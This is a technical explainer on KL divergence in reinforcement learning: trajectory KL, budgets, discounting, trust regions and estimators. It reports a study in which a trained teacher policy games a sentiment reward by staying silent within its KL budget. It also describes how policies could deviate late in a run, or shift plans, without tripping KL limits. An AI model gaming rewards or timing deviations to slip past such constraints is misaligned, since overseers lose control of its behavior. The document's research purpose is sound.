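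The proof pairs each program that predicts the human with a modified copy. The copy makes the same predictions until the event and afterwards predicts near-optimal pursuit of reward. If the modification takes Δ extra bits, the copy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions before the event, so the ratio of their weights stays the same until then. The baseline therefore gives every later action sequence at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The log-ratio for the whole remaining run is at most Δ ln 2 nats, however long the run is. With Δ = 30, the bound is 20.8 nats.

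A toy example shows why most of the KL comes from the early turns. Suppose the baseline models a teacher as a mixture, with weight 0.001 on a teacher who never speaks and 0.999 on one who stays silent on any given turn with probability 0.1. A policy that is always silent has per-step KLs of 2.29, 2.22, 1.70, 0.60 and 0.09 nats on the first five turns, and all later turns together add about 0.01. By the fifth turn, the baseline assigns silence a probability of 0.92. The total cannot exceed ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 nats, because the teacher who never speaks has weight 0.001.

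A policy can copy the baseline until a simple event occurs that has never happened before, and it will still have its whole KL budget left. More training data helps only slowly, because such events keep occurring. But the theorem is about an ideal predictor that no computer can run, so it can't establish what a neural network would do.

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model close to the state of the art at the time. Mixtral's base version played a student, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher's reward was the positivity of each student reply, as rated by a small sentiment model. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and Mixtral was also the teacher's baseline.

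The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token but couldn't find a suitable weight. A low penalty made little difference once the policy found a high-reward strategy, and a high one stopped it from learning. This is what one would expect if switching to that strategy is penalized once but brings rewards on every later turn. They instead gave the policy a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, and a network set the share of the remaining budget to use on each token.

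With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then usually did the same, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few replies, after which staying silent added very little KL divergence. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used almost all its budget trying to stay silent but could not do so reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing pairs of transcripts, preferred the baseline to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

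Cohen and colleagues then lengthened the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total budgets the same, which halved the average budget per token. This didn't make the teacher's behavior more normal. The proportion of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because once the teacher had used the KL divergence needed to switch to empty replies, a longer conversation only gave it more turns to leave empty.

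They also doubt, though nobody has counted, that 1 in 22,000 real training conversations contains a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like the student's. If they're right, the 10-nat policy was within 10 nats of Mixtral but further than that from the human text Mixtral had learned to imitate. The experiment was also small. It had seven training runs on a single task, and the researchers discarded one run because it had learned too little. Silence was a simple strategy in this setting, but the theorem's argument requires high-reward strategies to be simple in general, which the experiment doesn't show.

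The proposed remedy changes the baseline instead of the budget. A pessimistic imitator assigns each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the human gives it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy within b nats of this imitator is also within b nats of the human. Nobody has a practical version of the imitator, and a policy that stays close to it may have to ask for help often.

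### Totals or per-step limits

Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total KL divergence instead of the per-token average. The chain rule supports this advice for judging what a policy might do over a whole run. The total limits the probability of every event, whereas a per-token figure means little until it is multiplied by the length of the run.

A total KL budget alone still allows extreme behavior in rare states, and it lets a policy change its behavior in a few steps with large KL divergence. A per-step cap prevents both. Spreading 20 nats evenly over 256 tokens gives a cap of 0.078 nats per token. If the same cap applied to each turn of the toy baseline, the policy could raise the probability of silence on the first turn only from 10% to about 24%. But an even cap also blocks useful deviations, as in the door example.

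*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) aims to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted text by enforcing a total KL budget through per-step limits that adapt during the run. It uses a "safe" baseline model trained only on openly licensed text and a stronger model that may have memorized books. At each token, the method limits the KL divergence from the safe model to an allowance and finds the distribution closest to the stronger model's within that limit. If the allowances add up to at most K, the trajectory KL is also at most K.

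A constant allowance of K/T satisfies this condition, but He and colleagues call it "overly conservative", because the two models often agree and the unused part is lost. Their method carries the unused part forward, so the allowance for each token is the amount accrued so far, at K/T per token, minus the per-step KLs already used. If the prompt looks like the start of a memorized text, the method also subtracts an initial debt, so the first tokens come entirely from the safe model. The total stays within K in every run. Across six pairs of models, the method removed up to 75% of the measured difference in copying between the stronger model and the safe one, while keeping nearly all of the stronger model's fluency and factual accuracy.

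This schedule would have made an immediate switch to silence impossible. With K = 20 and T = 256, the first ten tokens can use at most 0.78 nats in total. But a policy that followed the baseline for 200 tokens would have almost 16 nats of unused budget, which may be enough to switch late in the run. Carrying unused budget forward gives up some of the protection of a constant cap.

A per-step limit also needs a good measure of change at a single step. The widely used training algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses only the probability ratio of the sampled token, and typically stops rewarding changes once that ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how this can mislead. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the range.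 Lowering a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, inside the range. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the per-step KL is 0.036 nats for the first change and 0.43 nats for the second. PPO would therefore restrict the first change and allow the second, even though the second has a KL about twelve times larger.

Some readers have questioned whether either kind of limit constrains the behavior that matters. A comment on the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* argues that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and barely restrains long-term plans, so a model can write fluent paragraphs that lead to the conclusion that it should cheat. The comment offers no data, but the chain rule shows how this could happen, since a change of plan may need only a few nats of divergence at a few tokens.

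In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader suggested penalizing divergence at several scales, from single tokens up to summaries of the whole text. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between summaries can't exceed the trajectory KL. A 20-nat limit on the trajectory therefore also limits the divergence between summaries to 20 nats, and a separate limit on summaries would help only if it were much lower. Another reader objected to imitation as a standard for tasks beyond human ability. One can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if no human would have taken some of the steps towards it. Any KL budget tight enough to exclude strange behavior may also exclude such steps.

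### Error bounds for long answers

In training, per-step limits also keep each update reliable. A rollout policy generates a batch of answers, which the trainer uses to improve a separate training policy. The two policies are never quite the same. Li and colleagues list three causes: the software that generates text rounds numbers differently from the software that trains the model, small numerical differences can send a token through different parts of the network, and the rollout policy may be several updates old.

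The trainer uses the rollout policy's answers to compute a surrogate objective, which estimates the improvement from an update. The surrogate adds up the effect of changing each token's probability but leaves out how a change at one token affects the text that follows. If the resulting error is smaller than the predicted improvement, the update is certain to help. Theorists therefore try to bound the error using a cap on the per-token KL.

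Li and colleagues consider a 4,096-token answer with a KL cap of 0.0001 nats per token, measured from the rollout policy. By the chain rule, the trajectory KL is at most 0.41 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance between the two policies' answers to √(0.41/2) ≈ 0.45. The older approach applies Pinsker's inequality to each token, which gives a distance of 0.0071, and adds up the results. The sum is 29, which is useless as a bound because total variation distance can't exceed 1. The sum grows in proportion to the answer length T, while the chain-rule bound grows only with √T. At this cap, the sum passes 1 after about 140 tokens and the chain-rule bound after 20,000.

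The surrogate's error at each token depends on how much the distributions of the preceding text differ. Li and colleagues bound this difference in several ways, three of which give the following limits on the total error. δ is the per-token cap, D is the trajectory KL, and the reward lies between 0 and 1.

| Bound on the shift in the preceding text | Bound on the error | Growth with T | Value in the example |
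|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of per-token distances | T(T − 1)δ | T² | 1,677 |
| Chain rule up to each token, then Pinsker | (4/3) T^1.5 δ | T^1.5 | 35 |
| Pinsker applied to the whole answer's KL | 2T√(δD) | T | 8.2 |

The value of 8.2 assumes that D is 0.01 nats, but the cap allows up to 0.41. At 0.41 nats, the same formula gives 52, which is worse than the bound that grows as T^1.5. The linear bound is better only when D is below four ninths of Tδ, or about 0.18 nats here.

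All three values exceed 1, the highest possible reward, so none of them can guarantee that an update helps. The error can in principle exceed 1, because the surrogate adds up contributions from 4,096 tokens and can be as large as 29. But the true change in expected reward is at most 0.45, so the error is at most about 29.4, which is already tighter than the bound of 35.

For the T^1.5 bound to fall below 1, δ must be less than 0.75/T^1.5, which is about 0.000003 nats per token for 4,096 tokens. The trajectory KL is then at most 0.012 nats. Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long answers, but even their tightest bound in the worked example is 4.1. It uses measured distances as well as KL.

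Their training method discards every answer in which some token exceeds the cap. In experiments on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it kept training stable where PPO's clipping didn't. The caps, 0.05 nats for the largest per-token KL or 0.001 for the average, were far too loose for the bounds to apply. With looser caps of 0.1 and 0.002, neither worked alone, but the two together did. This supports using both kinds of cap, but the support is experimental and doesn't follow from the theorems.

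A cap on the largest per-token KL rejects long answers more often than short ones. If each token independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of exceeding the cap, about 66% of 4,096-token answers pass, but only 1.7% of answers ten times as long do. Li and colleagues propose variants that average over the answer to reduce this bias.

Another bound by Qi and colleagues also uses an average. When the reward is at most 1, it equals four times the expected sum of per-token total variation distances. If every token were at the cap of 0.0001 nats, the bound would be 116. If the distributions hardly differ at most tokens and the expected sum is below 0.25, the bound is below 1 for any length.

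Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, set stricter limits for early tokens than for late ones, because in their error bound a deviation at token t has a weight proportional to T − t, the number of tokens still to come. They also limit the weighted average deviation up to each point, so larger deviations at earlier tokens leave less room for the next one. In trajectory KL, by contrast, a nat counts the same wherever it occurs. The extra weight on early tokens comes from the surrogate, which leaves out the effect of each change on later text.

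If the cap on single tokens stays the same, adding a limit on the running average multiplies the T² bound by the ratio of that limit to the cap. Halving the average limit halves the bound, which would still be about 840 in the 4,096-token example. The stronger evidence for the method is again experimental. It had the best average scores on three years of a US mathematics competition, for models of several sizes.

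*Train What You Deploy* (2026), on training a coding assistant, instead divides a total budget among positions using weights the developer fixes in advance. The developer can reserve more for late turns, or for tokens next to tool calls, and an answer that ends early leaves some of the budget unused. The guarantee holds only if every answer the rollout policy could write stays within the budget. Checking a training batch can reveal a violation but can't rule one out.

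## Discounting and endless horizons

Many reinforcement learning objectives give later steps less weight, by multiplying whatever happens at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. For per-step KLs this gives the discounted sum

D = E over runs of π of [ Σₜ γ^t KL(π(· | sₜ)‖π₀(· | sₜ)) ], with t starting at 0.

Trajectory KL gives every step a weight of 1, so the discounted sum is smaller than the KL between full trajectories unless γ = 1 or the policies agree at every step after step 0.

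Some papers switch from an undiscounted trajectory KL to a discounted one without explanation. In an appendix to their work on behavior priors, Tirumala and colleagues start from the expected discounted reward minus the undiscounted trajectory KL. Factoring the trajectory probabilities gives each log-ratio a weight of 1, but in the next line the weights are γ^t. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes a discounted penalty as a measure of closeness between trajectories, although the trajectory KL in its general framework has no discount.

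The two versions have different best policies. If the reward is discounted and the penalty isn't, a nat at step t is weighted 1/γ^t times as heavily, relative to reward, as a nat at the start. At γ = 0.99 and step 500, that is 152 times as heavily, so the best policy moves back toward the baseline as the run goes on. If both are discounted, the weight of a nat relative to reward is the same at every step. Both papers state their main objective in the fully discounted form, so the mismatch affects what the penalty means more than how the methods work.

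### Stopping at a random time

The discounted sum equals the KL divergence between trajectories of π and π₀ that stop at a random step. After each action, the run continues with probability γ and otherwise stops, regardless of the state or policy. The run therefore reaches step t with probability γ^t, and the step H of its last action equals h with probability (1 − γ)γ^h.

To prove this, apply the two-variable chain rule to H and the run up to H. The distribution of H is the same under both policies, so H contributes nothing. Given H = h, the run has h + 1 actions, and its trajectory KL is k₀ + k₁ + … + k_h, where kₜ is the per-step KL at step t, averaged over the states π reaches then. Averaging over H gives

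KL(stopped runs of π‖stopped runs of π₀) = Σₕ (1 − γ)γ^h (k₀ + … + k_h) = Σₜ γ^t kₜ.

The last step collects the terms for each t. The term kₜ appears whenever h is at least t, which has probability γ^t. None of the terms is negative, so reordering them doesn't change the sum, even if it is infinite. The stopping time has to be independent of the run, because if runs stopped more often in some states than in others, the average at step t would cover only the states of runs that had not yet stopped.

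*Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* uses this construction with a different second distribution, which gives extra weight to high-reward runs. The total weight of runs of all lengths can then be infinite. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward prevents this and leaves the best policy unchanged. The problem doesn't arise when the second distribution comes from a baseline policy, because the probabilities of its stopped runs add up to 1.

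In the door example, let the door be step 0 and γ = 0.9. The ten later steps have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 5.862, so

D = 1.614 + 0.4 × 1.758 × 5.862 ≈ 5.74 nats,

compared with 8.65 nats for the full trajectories. All stopped runs include the door, but only 35% of them last until the final step. (Some papers number the first step 1, which multiplies the result by another 0.9 and gives 5.16.)

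### Discounted state visitation

The discounted sum can also be written as a sum over states. The discounted state visitation of π is

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γ^t Pr(sₜ = s under π).

This is the probability that a stopped run takes its last action in state s, so it adds up to 1 over all states. Then

D = [1/(1 − γ)] × Σₛ d(s) KL(π(· | s)‖π₀(· | s)).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the average number of actions before stopping, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It multiplies an average per-step KL. Papers differ in whether they include the factor, so at γ = 0.99 two figures for the same pair of policies can differ a hundredfold.

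For the door example, a terminal state covers the time after the eleventh step:

| State | Visitation under π | Visitation under π₀ | Per-step KL of π from π₀ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the door | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.614 |
| Inside | 0.234 | 0.005 | 1.758 |
| Outside | 0.352 | 0.582 | 0 |
| Finished | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0 |

The average per-step KL is 0.1 × 1.614 + 0.234 × 1.758 ≈ 0.574 nats, and ten times this is 5.74.

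The discounted state-action visitation is the distribution of the last state-action pair before stopping. That pair is a function of the stopped trajectory, so by the data-processing inequality the KL divergence between the two policies' visitations is at most D. In the door example, this divergence is 1.31 nats. The two-variable chain rule splits it into 0.74 nats for the difference in how often the policies visit each state and 0.574 nats for the difference in their actions there. The total is well below D = 5.74 nats but more than twice the average of 0.574 nats, so the average gives an upper bound only when multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

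The bound is useful because a policy's expected discounted reward depends only on its visitation distribution, and equals 1/(1 − γ) times the expected reward of the last state-action pair. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality therefore limits the difference between the two policies' expected discounted rewards to √(D/2)/(1 − γ).

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, show that the average per-step KL is also a Bregman divergence between the two visitations. A Bregman divergence is the gap between a convex function at one point and its tangent from another point. The function here is

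F(m) = Σ m(s, a) ln [ m(s, a) / d(s) ],

where m is a state-action visitation and d(s) is its total over actions. The slope of F at π₀'s visitation is ln π₀(a | s), so the tangent's value at π's visitation is Σ m(s, a) ln π₀(a | s). Subtracting this from F(m) leaves the average log-ratio, which is the average per-step KL.

The discounted sum is therefore a convex function of π's visitation, though not necessarily of π's action probabilities. Kubo and colleagues use this to balance several competing rewards. Each update maximizes a weighted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. For finite processes solved exactly, they prove that the gap to the best achievable value is at most a constant divided by the number of updates.

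### Regret as a divergence

Regret is the difference between the best possible score and the score a policy gets. When the score is the expected discounted reward plus the discounted entropy of the policy's actions, the regret is itself a discounted sum of KLs. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that

(1 − γ) × regret of π = Σₛ d(s) KL(π(· | s)‖π*(· | s)),

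where π* is the best policy and d is the discounted visitation of π. By the stopping argument, the regret is the KL divergence of π's stopped runs from those of π*.

The proof starts from the formula for the best policy, ln π*(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s), where r is the reward and V(s) is the best score from state s onwards. Rearranging it gives

r(s, a) − ln π(a | s) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − ln [ π(a | s) / π*(a | s) ].

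The left side, averaged over π's actions, is the reward plus the entropy at one step. When we sum the steps with weights γ^t, the V terms cancel between neighboring steps and leave only V(s₀), whose average is the score of π*. The log-ratios add up to the discounted sum of KLs, so π's score falls short of π*'s by that sum.

The same argument works for a KL penalty with coefficient β, and the regret is then β times the discounted sum of KLs. In the door example, with a reward of 1 per press, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the best policy tries the door with probability 0.093, compared with 0.345 without discounting, because the KL penalty at the door comes immediately and the rewards for pressing come later. The best policy scores 0.0437. The baseline incurs no penalty and scores 0.0047, so its regret is 0.039. The discounted sum of the baseline's KLs from the best policy is 0.078 nats, and multiplying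 it by β also gives 0.039.

The identity also clarifies the reward-weighted runs of control as inference, which no policy may be able to reproduce. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes* shows that a policy's score is a constant minus a multiple of its KL divergence from the reward-weighted distribution of stopped runs. Combining this with the regret identity gives

KL(π‖reward-weighted) = KL(π‖π*) + KL(π*‖reward-weighted).

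Training can reduce the first term on the right to zero. The other term comes from randomness in the starting state, the transitions and the stopping time, which no policy controls.

Tran and colleagues use the identity in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its recorded behavior. They aim to predict how each of many agents with different preferences will act after the environment changes. They bound the score lost through errors in the inferred rewards, and the identity turns this into a bound on how far the predicted choices are from the best ones. The identity weights each state by the predicted policy's own visits to it, so a wrong prediction in a state that policy never reaches adds nothing to the total.

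The method pools the recordings of all the agents. Its return showed no clear decline when a simulated recommender system was changed so that agents spent more time in states missing from their own recordings. Two established methods lost about 17 percentage points of return for every extra 10% of time in such states.

### Late deviations

A limit on the discounted sum only weakly constrains what a policy does late in a run. With γ = 0.99, a single 10-nat deviation at step 500 adds only 10 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.066 nats to the sum.

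| Step | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Cost of a 10-nat deviation (nats) | Largest deviation within a 1-nat discounted limit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.066 | 152 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 | 23,000 |

A divergence of ten nats allows a complete change of behavior, but at step 500 it would hardly count toward the discounted limit. If discounting is treated as a chance of stopping at each step, fewer than 1% of runs last that long.

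A bound on the discounted sum limits divergence more tightly early in the run. If the sum is at most B, the undiscounted KL over the first n steps is at most B/γ^(n−1). At γ = 0.99, this is 2.7B for 100 steps but 152B for 501 steps, which is usually too large to be useful.

When the objective discounts rewards and penalties at the same rate, the policy faces the same trade-off at step 500 as at step 0, so discounting gives it no reason to wait before deviating. Discounting only the penalty does create an incentive to wait. The effective penalty per nat at step 500 is then 0.0066β, while the reward keeps its full weight, so a policy that can choose when to deviate should do so late.

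Even with matching discounts, the limit is a poor safeguard if harm matters equally at every step, because it counts later deviations less. For example, a robot does as much damage by knocking someone over in its ninth minute as in its first.

Discounting is still useful because it keeps the total bounded. If the per-step KL is never more than k, the discounted sum is at most k/(1 − γ), however long the run. Discounted sums of bounded rewards are bounded in the same way, which is why *Policy evaluation from a single path* can define the value of a state as an infinite discounted sum under mild conditions.

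Discounting also allows stationary policies, which act the same way in a state whenever they reach it. Under random stopping, the chance of stopping is the same at every step, so at γ = 0.99 a run that has already lasted 500 steps has as many steps ahead of it, on average, as a new one. The best choice therefore depends only on the state, and a learning algorithm needs one value per state instead of one per state and step. With a fixed horizon, the best choice can also depend on the number of steps left. For example, if the door could be tried at any time, trying it on the last step would be pointless.

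These advantages apply to training, and a developer can train with a discount and still measure the undiscounted KL over a fixed number of steps afterwards. Language models that answer a prompt need neither advantage, because their answers end and the text so far already shows how many tokens the model has written. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' choice of γ = 1.

### Endless runs without discounting

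Without discounting, the KL over the first n steps is k₀ + k₁ + … + kₙ₋₁. This sum never falls as n grows, and its limit is the KL divergence between the two distributions over endless runs. The limit is infinite if kₜ doesn't shrink to zero, and it can be infinite even if kₜ does. For example, if kₜ = 1/(t + 1), the sum is only 14.4 nats after a million steps but grows without bound. If kₜ = 1/(t + 1)², the sum never exceeds 1.65 nats.

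The total KL divergence can be infinite even when an observer might never learn which policy is acting. Suppose runs in the door example never end. π still gets inside 40% of the time, and from then on each step adds 1.758 nats, so the average total is infinite. But in the other 60% of its runs, π stays outside forever and acts exactly as π₀ does. Those runs give no evidence after the first step, and the total variation distance between the two policies' runs stays at about 0.498.

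When the total is infinite, the natural measure is the KL rate, the limit of the n-step KL divided by n. It is easiest to calculate for a stationary chain, in which the distribution of states under π is the same at every step. If d∞ is that distribution, every kₜ has the same value, and

KL rate = Σₛ d∞(s) KL(π(· | s)‖π₀(· | s)).

The n-step KL is then n times the rate. Many chains only approach their stationary distribution over time. They have the same rate, but their early steps contribute an extra term to the total KL. For example, the cart from the linear-Gaussian example has a KL rate of 0.2 nats per step in the long run. Starting two units off center adds 2.4 nats in total, so 1,000 pushes give about 202.4 nats.

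The rate is also the limit of the discounted average as γ approaches 1. For the cart at γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is 22.4 nats and the average is 0.224, slightly above the rate because discounting gives early steps more weight. In the endless door example, the rate is 0.4 × 1.758 ≈ 0.70 nats per step, but no single run has that long-run average, because a run that gets inside averages 1.758 and any other run averages 0.

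A policy with a positive KL rate will exceed any finite KL budget if it runs long enough. If the total over an endless run is at most B, then kₜ must shrink to zero, and by Pinsker's inequality, so must the average total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions. The per-step KLs along a run also have a finite expected sum, so with probability 1 they shrink to zero within the run. The expected number of steps with a per-step KL of at least ε is at most B/ε. For example, with a budget of 10 nats, π can differ from π₀ by 0.01 nats or more at no more than 1,000 steps on average.

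If both policies are stationary and there are finitely many states, the policies must agree in every state that π is expected to visit infinitely many times, but they can differ in states that it is expected to visit only finitely many times.

Convergence can happen arbitrarily late, because π can match π₀ for the first million steps and use its whole KL budget afterward. Convergence is also guaranteed only along trajectories sampled from π, so the policies can differ forever in states that π₀ visits and π avoids.

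Convergence also does not mean that π returns to the baseline's original behavior. If the baseline's predictions depend on the history, the baseline can move towards π instead, as in the earlier example of the always-silent policy.

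## Estimating trajectory KL from sampled runs

The door example is small enough to work out trajectory KL by hand. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, which is too many to sum over. In many other environments, the transition probabilities are unknown. In both cases, researchers usually estimate trajectory KL from a sample of runs.

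This doesn't require a transition model. The transition terms cancel in each run's log-ratio, and running π in the real environment samples states from π's own state distribution. So it's enough to run π, record the states and actions, look up the probability each policy gives to each recorded action, and add up the log-ratios. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes this procedure for language models, where developers generate text with the trained model and score the same tokens under the reference model. They watch the estimate during training because a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

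### Three unbiased estimators

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true value. The sum of log-ratios along a run of π is unbiased, since its average is the first of the three equivalent forms of trajectory KL. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, called this estimator k1. (The name has nothing to do with the averages kₜ in the previous section.)

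A drawback of k1 is that it can be negative. In the door example, half of π's runs have a log-ratio of −0.683, so an average over five runs has a 3% chance of being negative, although the true KL is 8.65 nats.

Schulman's k3 adds a correction to the log-ratio. Let r = π₀(a | s)/π(a | s), with π's probability now in the denominator. Then

k3 = −ln r + (r − 1).

The first part is k1. The whole expression is never negative, because ln r ≤ r − 1. It is also unbiased, because r averages 1 over π's actions:

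Σₐ π(a | s) × [ π₀(a | s)/π(a | s) ] = Σₐ π₀(a | s) = 1.

The correction r − 1 therefore averages zero in every state, and adding it at each step leaves the expected total unchanged. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) give this proof for language models in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The correction tends to be low when −ln r is high, so it can cancel some of the noise. Statisticians call such a term a control variate.

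The proof for k3 requires π to give positive probability to every action that π₀ can take, a condition k1 doesn't need. Otherwise the sum covers only part of π₀'s probability and r averages less than 1. For the coin that always lands heads, k1 gives the true divergence from a fair coin, 0.693 nats, on every toss. But r is always 0.5, so k3 gives 0.193 nats on every toss, and averaging more tosses doesn't reduce the error.

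The third estimator uses the recorded states but not the recorded actions. It calculates the exact per-step KL from the two full action distributions at each visited state and sums the results along the run. It is unbiased by the per-step form of the identity, and it can't be negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, proposed it for language models as a Rao–Blackwellized estimator. Rao–Blackwellizing an estimate means replacing it with its average given part of the data. Here the average is over the next action, given the state.

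Suppose a run of π opens the door and then presses the button in nine of the next ten steps. The k1 estimate is the run's log-ratio, ln 50 + 8 × ln 9 ≈ 21.49. The k3 estimate is 20.51, with 2.93 from trying the door, 1.31 from each press and 5.80 from the single non-press. The exact per-step KLs add up to 1.614 + 17.578 ≈ 19.19, however many of the ten steps are presses.

Schulman's post also covers k2, which is half the squared log-ratio. It is biased, but only slightly when the two distributions are close. For two normal distributions with a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, the bias is 0.2% of the true value, and at 0.5 nats it is 25%. In simulations from *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025), k2 had a smaller error than k1 in small samples but a larger error in large samples, because averaging reduces variance but not bias.

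These results concern the value of the KL divergence. Differentiating an unbiased estimate of the value doesn't generally give an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

### Applying k3 to whole runs

One can calculate k3 at each step and add up the results, or calculate it once from the whole-run ratio R = Pr(τ | π₀)/Pr(τ | π). Both versions are unbiased when π can take every action that π₀ can. The two versions are identical for k1, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, but very different for k3, because R is the product of the per-step ratios and can become very large.

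| Estimator, door example | Average (nats) | Standard deviation for one run (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 8.65 | 10.9 |
| k3 at each step, summed | 8.65 | 10.1 |
| Exact per-step KLs, summed | 8.65 | 8.6 |
| k3 on the whole-run ratio | 8.65 | 444 |

Nearly 99% of the variance in the last row comes from runs in which π gets inside and never presses the button. Such runs occur once in 25 billion, but R is about 70 million when they do. A sample of a million runs would almost certainly include none of them, and its standard deviation would most likely be about 10. The usual check on an estimate's precision can therefore miss the problem.

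A formula shows when the correction helps. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance between the log-ratio and R − 1 is −KL(π‖π₀) − KL(π₀‖π). It follows that

variance of k3 = variance of k1 + variance of R − 2 × [ KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π) ].

So k3 has lower variance than k1 only if the variance of R is less than twice the sum of the two KL divergences. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and different means. The first two rows below correspond to his tests, and the others follow from the formula.

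| True KL (nats) | Standard deviation of k1 | Standard deviation of k3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 4.5 | 3.0 | 90 |

For these distributions, k3 is better when the KL is below about 0.63 nats and worse when it is above. The KL for a single token is usually well below that level, and the KL for a whole answer is often above it.

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, and in every state the action distributions of π and π₀ are two such normal distributions with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. The trajectory KL is then 10 nats. For a single run, k1 has a standard deviation of 4.5 nats, compared with 0.45 nats for the sum of per-step k3 values and about 22,000 nats for k3 applied to the whole-run ratio. Summing the exact per-step KL divergences gives 10 nats in every run.

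Multiplying the correction by a coefficient other than 1 also gives an unbiased estimator, so one could choose the coefficient that minimizes the variance. For whole runs, the correction then cannot increase the variance, but it usually reduces it only slightly. In the door example, the best coefficient is about 0.00005, which leaves k1 almost unchanged.

### Measurements on GPT-2

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their reference model was a version trained on film reviews. They trained a copy of it further to write positive reviews, then measured the copy's KL divergence from the reference model. They used the first two to eight tokens of 512 real reviews as prompts and generated 4,000 continuations of each.

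| Estimator | One sample per prompt (nats) | Ten samples per prompt (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 on the whole-answer ratio | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact per-token KLs, summed | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations aggregated over the prompts. If they describe the average over all 512 continuations, the standard deviation for a single continuation is about √512 ≈ 23 times as large, or 3.6 nats for k1, 2.5 for the exact KLs and 57 for k3. Using the exact KLs instead of k1 lowers the reported standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. This cuts the variance by about half, so the exact KLs need about half as many samples for the same precision.

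With the best coefficient, the whole-answer correction did no better than k1. The paper also reports 6.76 ± 0.16 for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each distinct answer by its probability divided by its chance of appearing in the sample.

The k3 estimator was most unstable for neutral and negative prompts. The reference model often continues these with a negative review, which the trained model seldom writes, so R is huge when the trained model does write one.

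In theory, k3 should also average 6.76. Amini and colleagues attribute its lower average of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing R. Unsampled answers could also explain it. R has a true average of 1, but much of that can come from answers too rare to appear among 4,000 samples, in which case the sample average of R is below 1. A sample average of 0.52 would account for the whole gap of 0.48 nats.

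k3 performed poorly on whole answers, but the experiment didn't test it at each token. According to Shah and colleagues, training software commonly uses the token-level version, so the poor result isn't evidence against what most developers use.

### Do exact per-step KLs always reduce the variance?

The exact per-step sum can have a higher variance than k1 over a run of several steps, although Amini and colleagues state as a theorem that it never does. Their claim holds for a single step, since averaging over the action can only remove noise.

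In the door example, the standard deviation falls from 10.9 to 8.6 nats, consistent with the theorem. The remaining 8.6 nats come entirely from which states π visits, because the exact sum is 19.19 in the 40% of runs that get inside and 1.61 in the rest. Averaging over these two outcomes as well would require the door's success probability, which is part of a transition model.

A two-step process gives the opposite result. π first picks a or b with equal probability, while π₀ picks a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9. After a, the policies agree. After b, π always takes the same action, which π₀ takes with probability 1/9.

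| First action | Log-ratio, step 1 | Log-ratio, step 2 | k1 | Exact KL, step 1 | Exact KL, step 2 | Exact sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ln 5 | 0 | 1.609 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |
| b | ln(5/9) | ln 9 | 1.609 | 0.511 | 2.197 | 2.708 |

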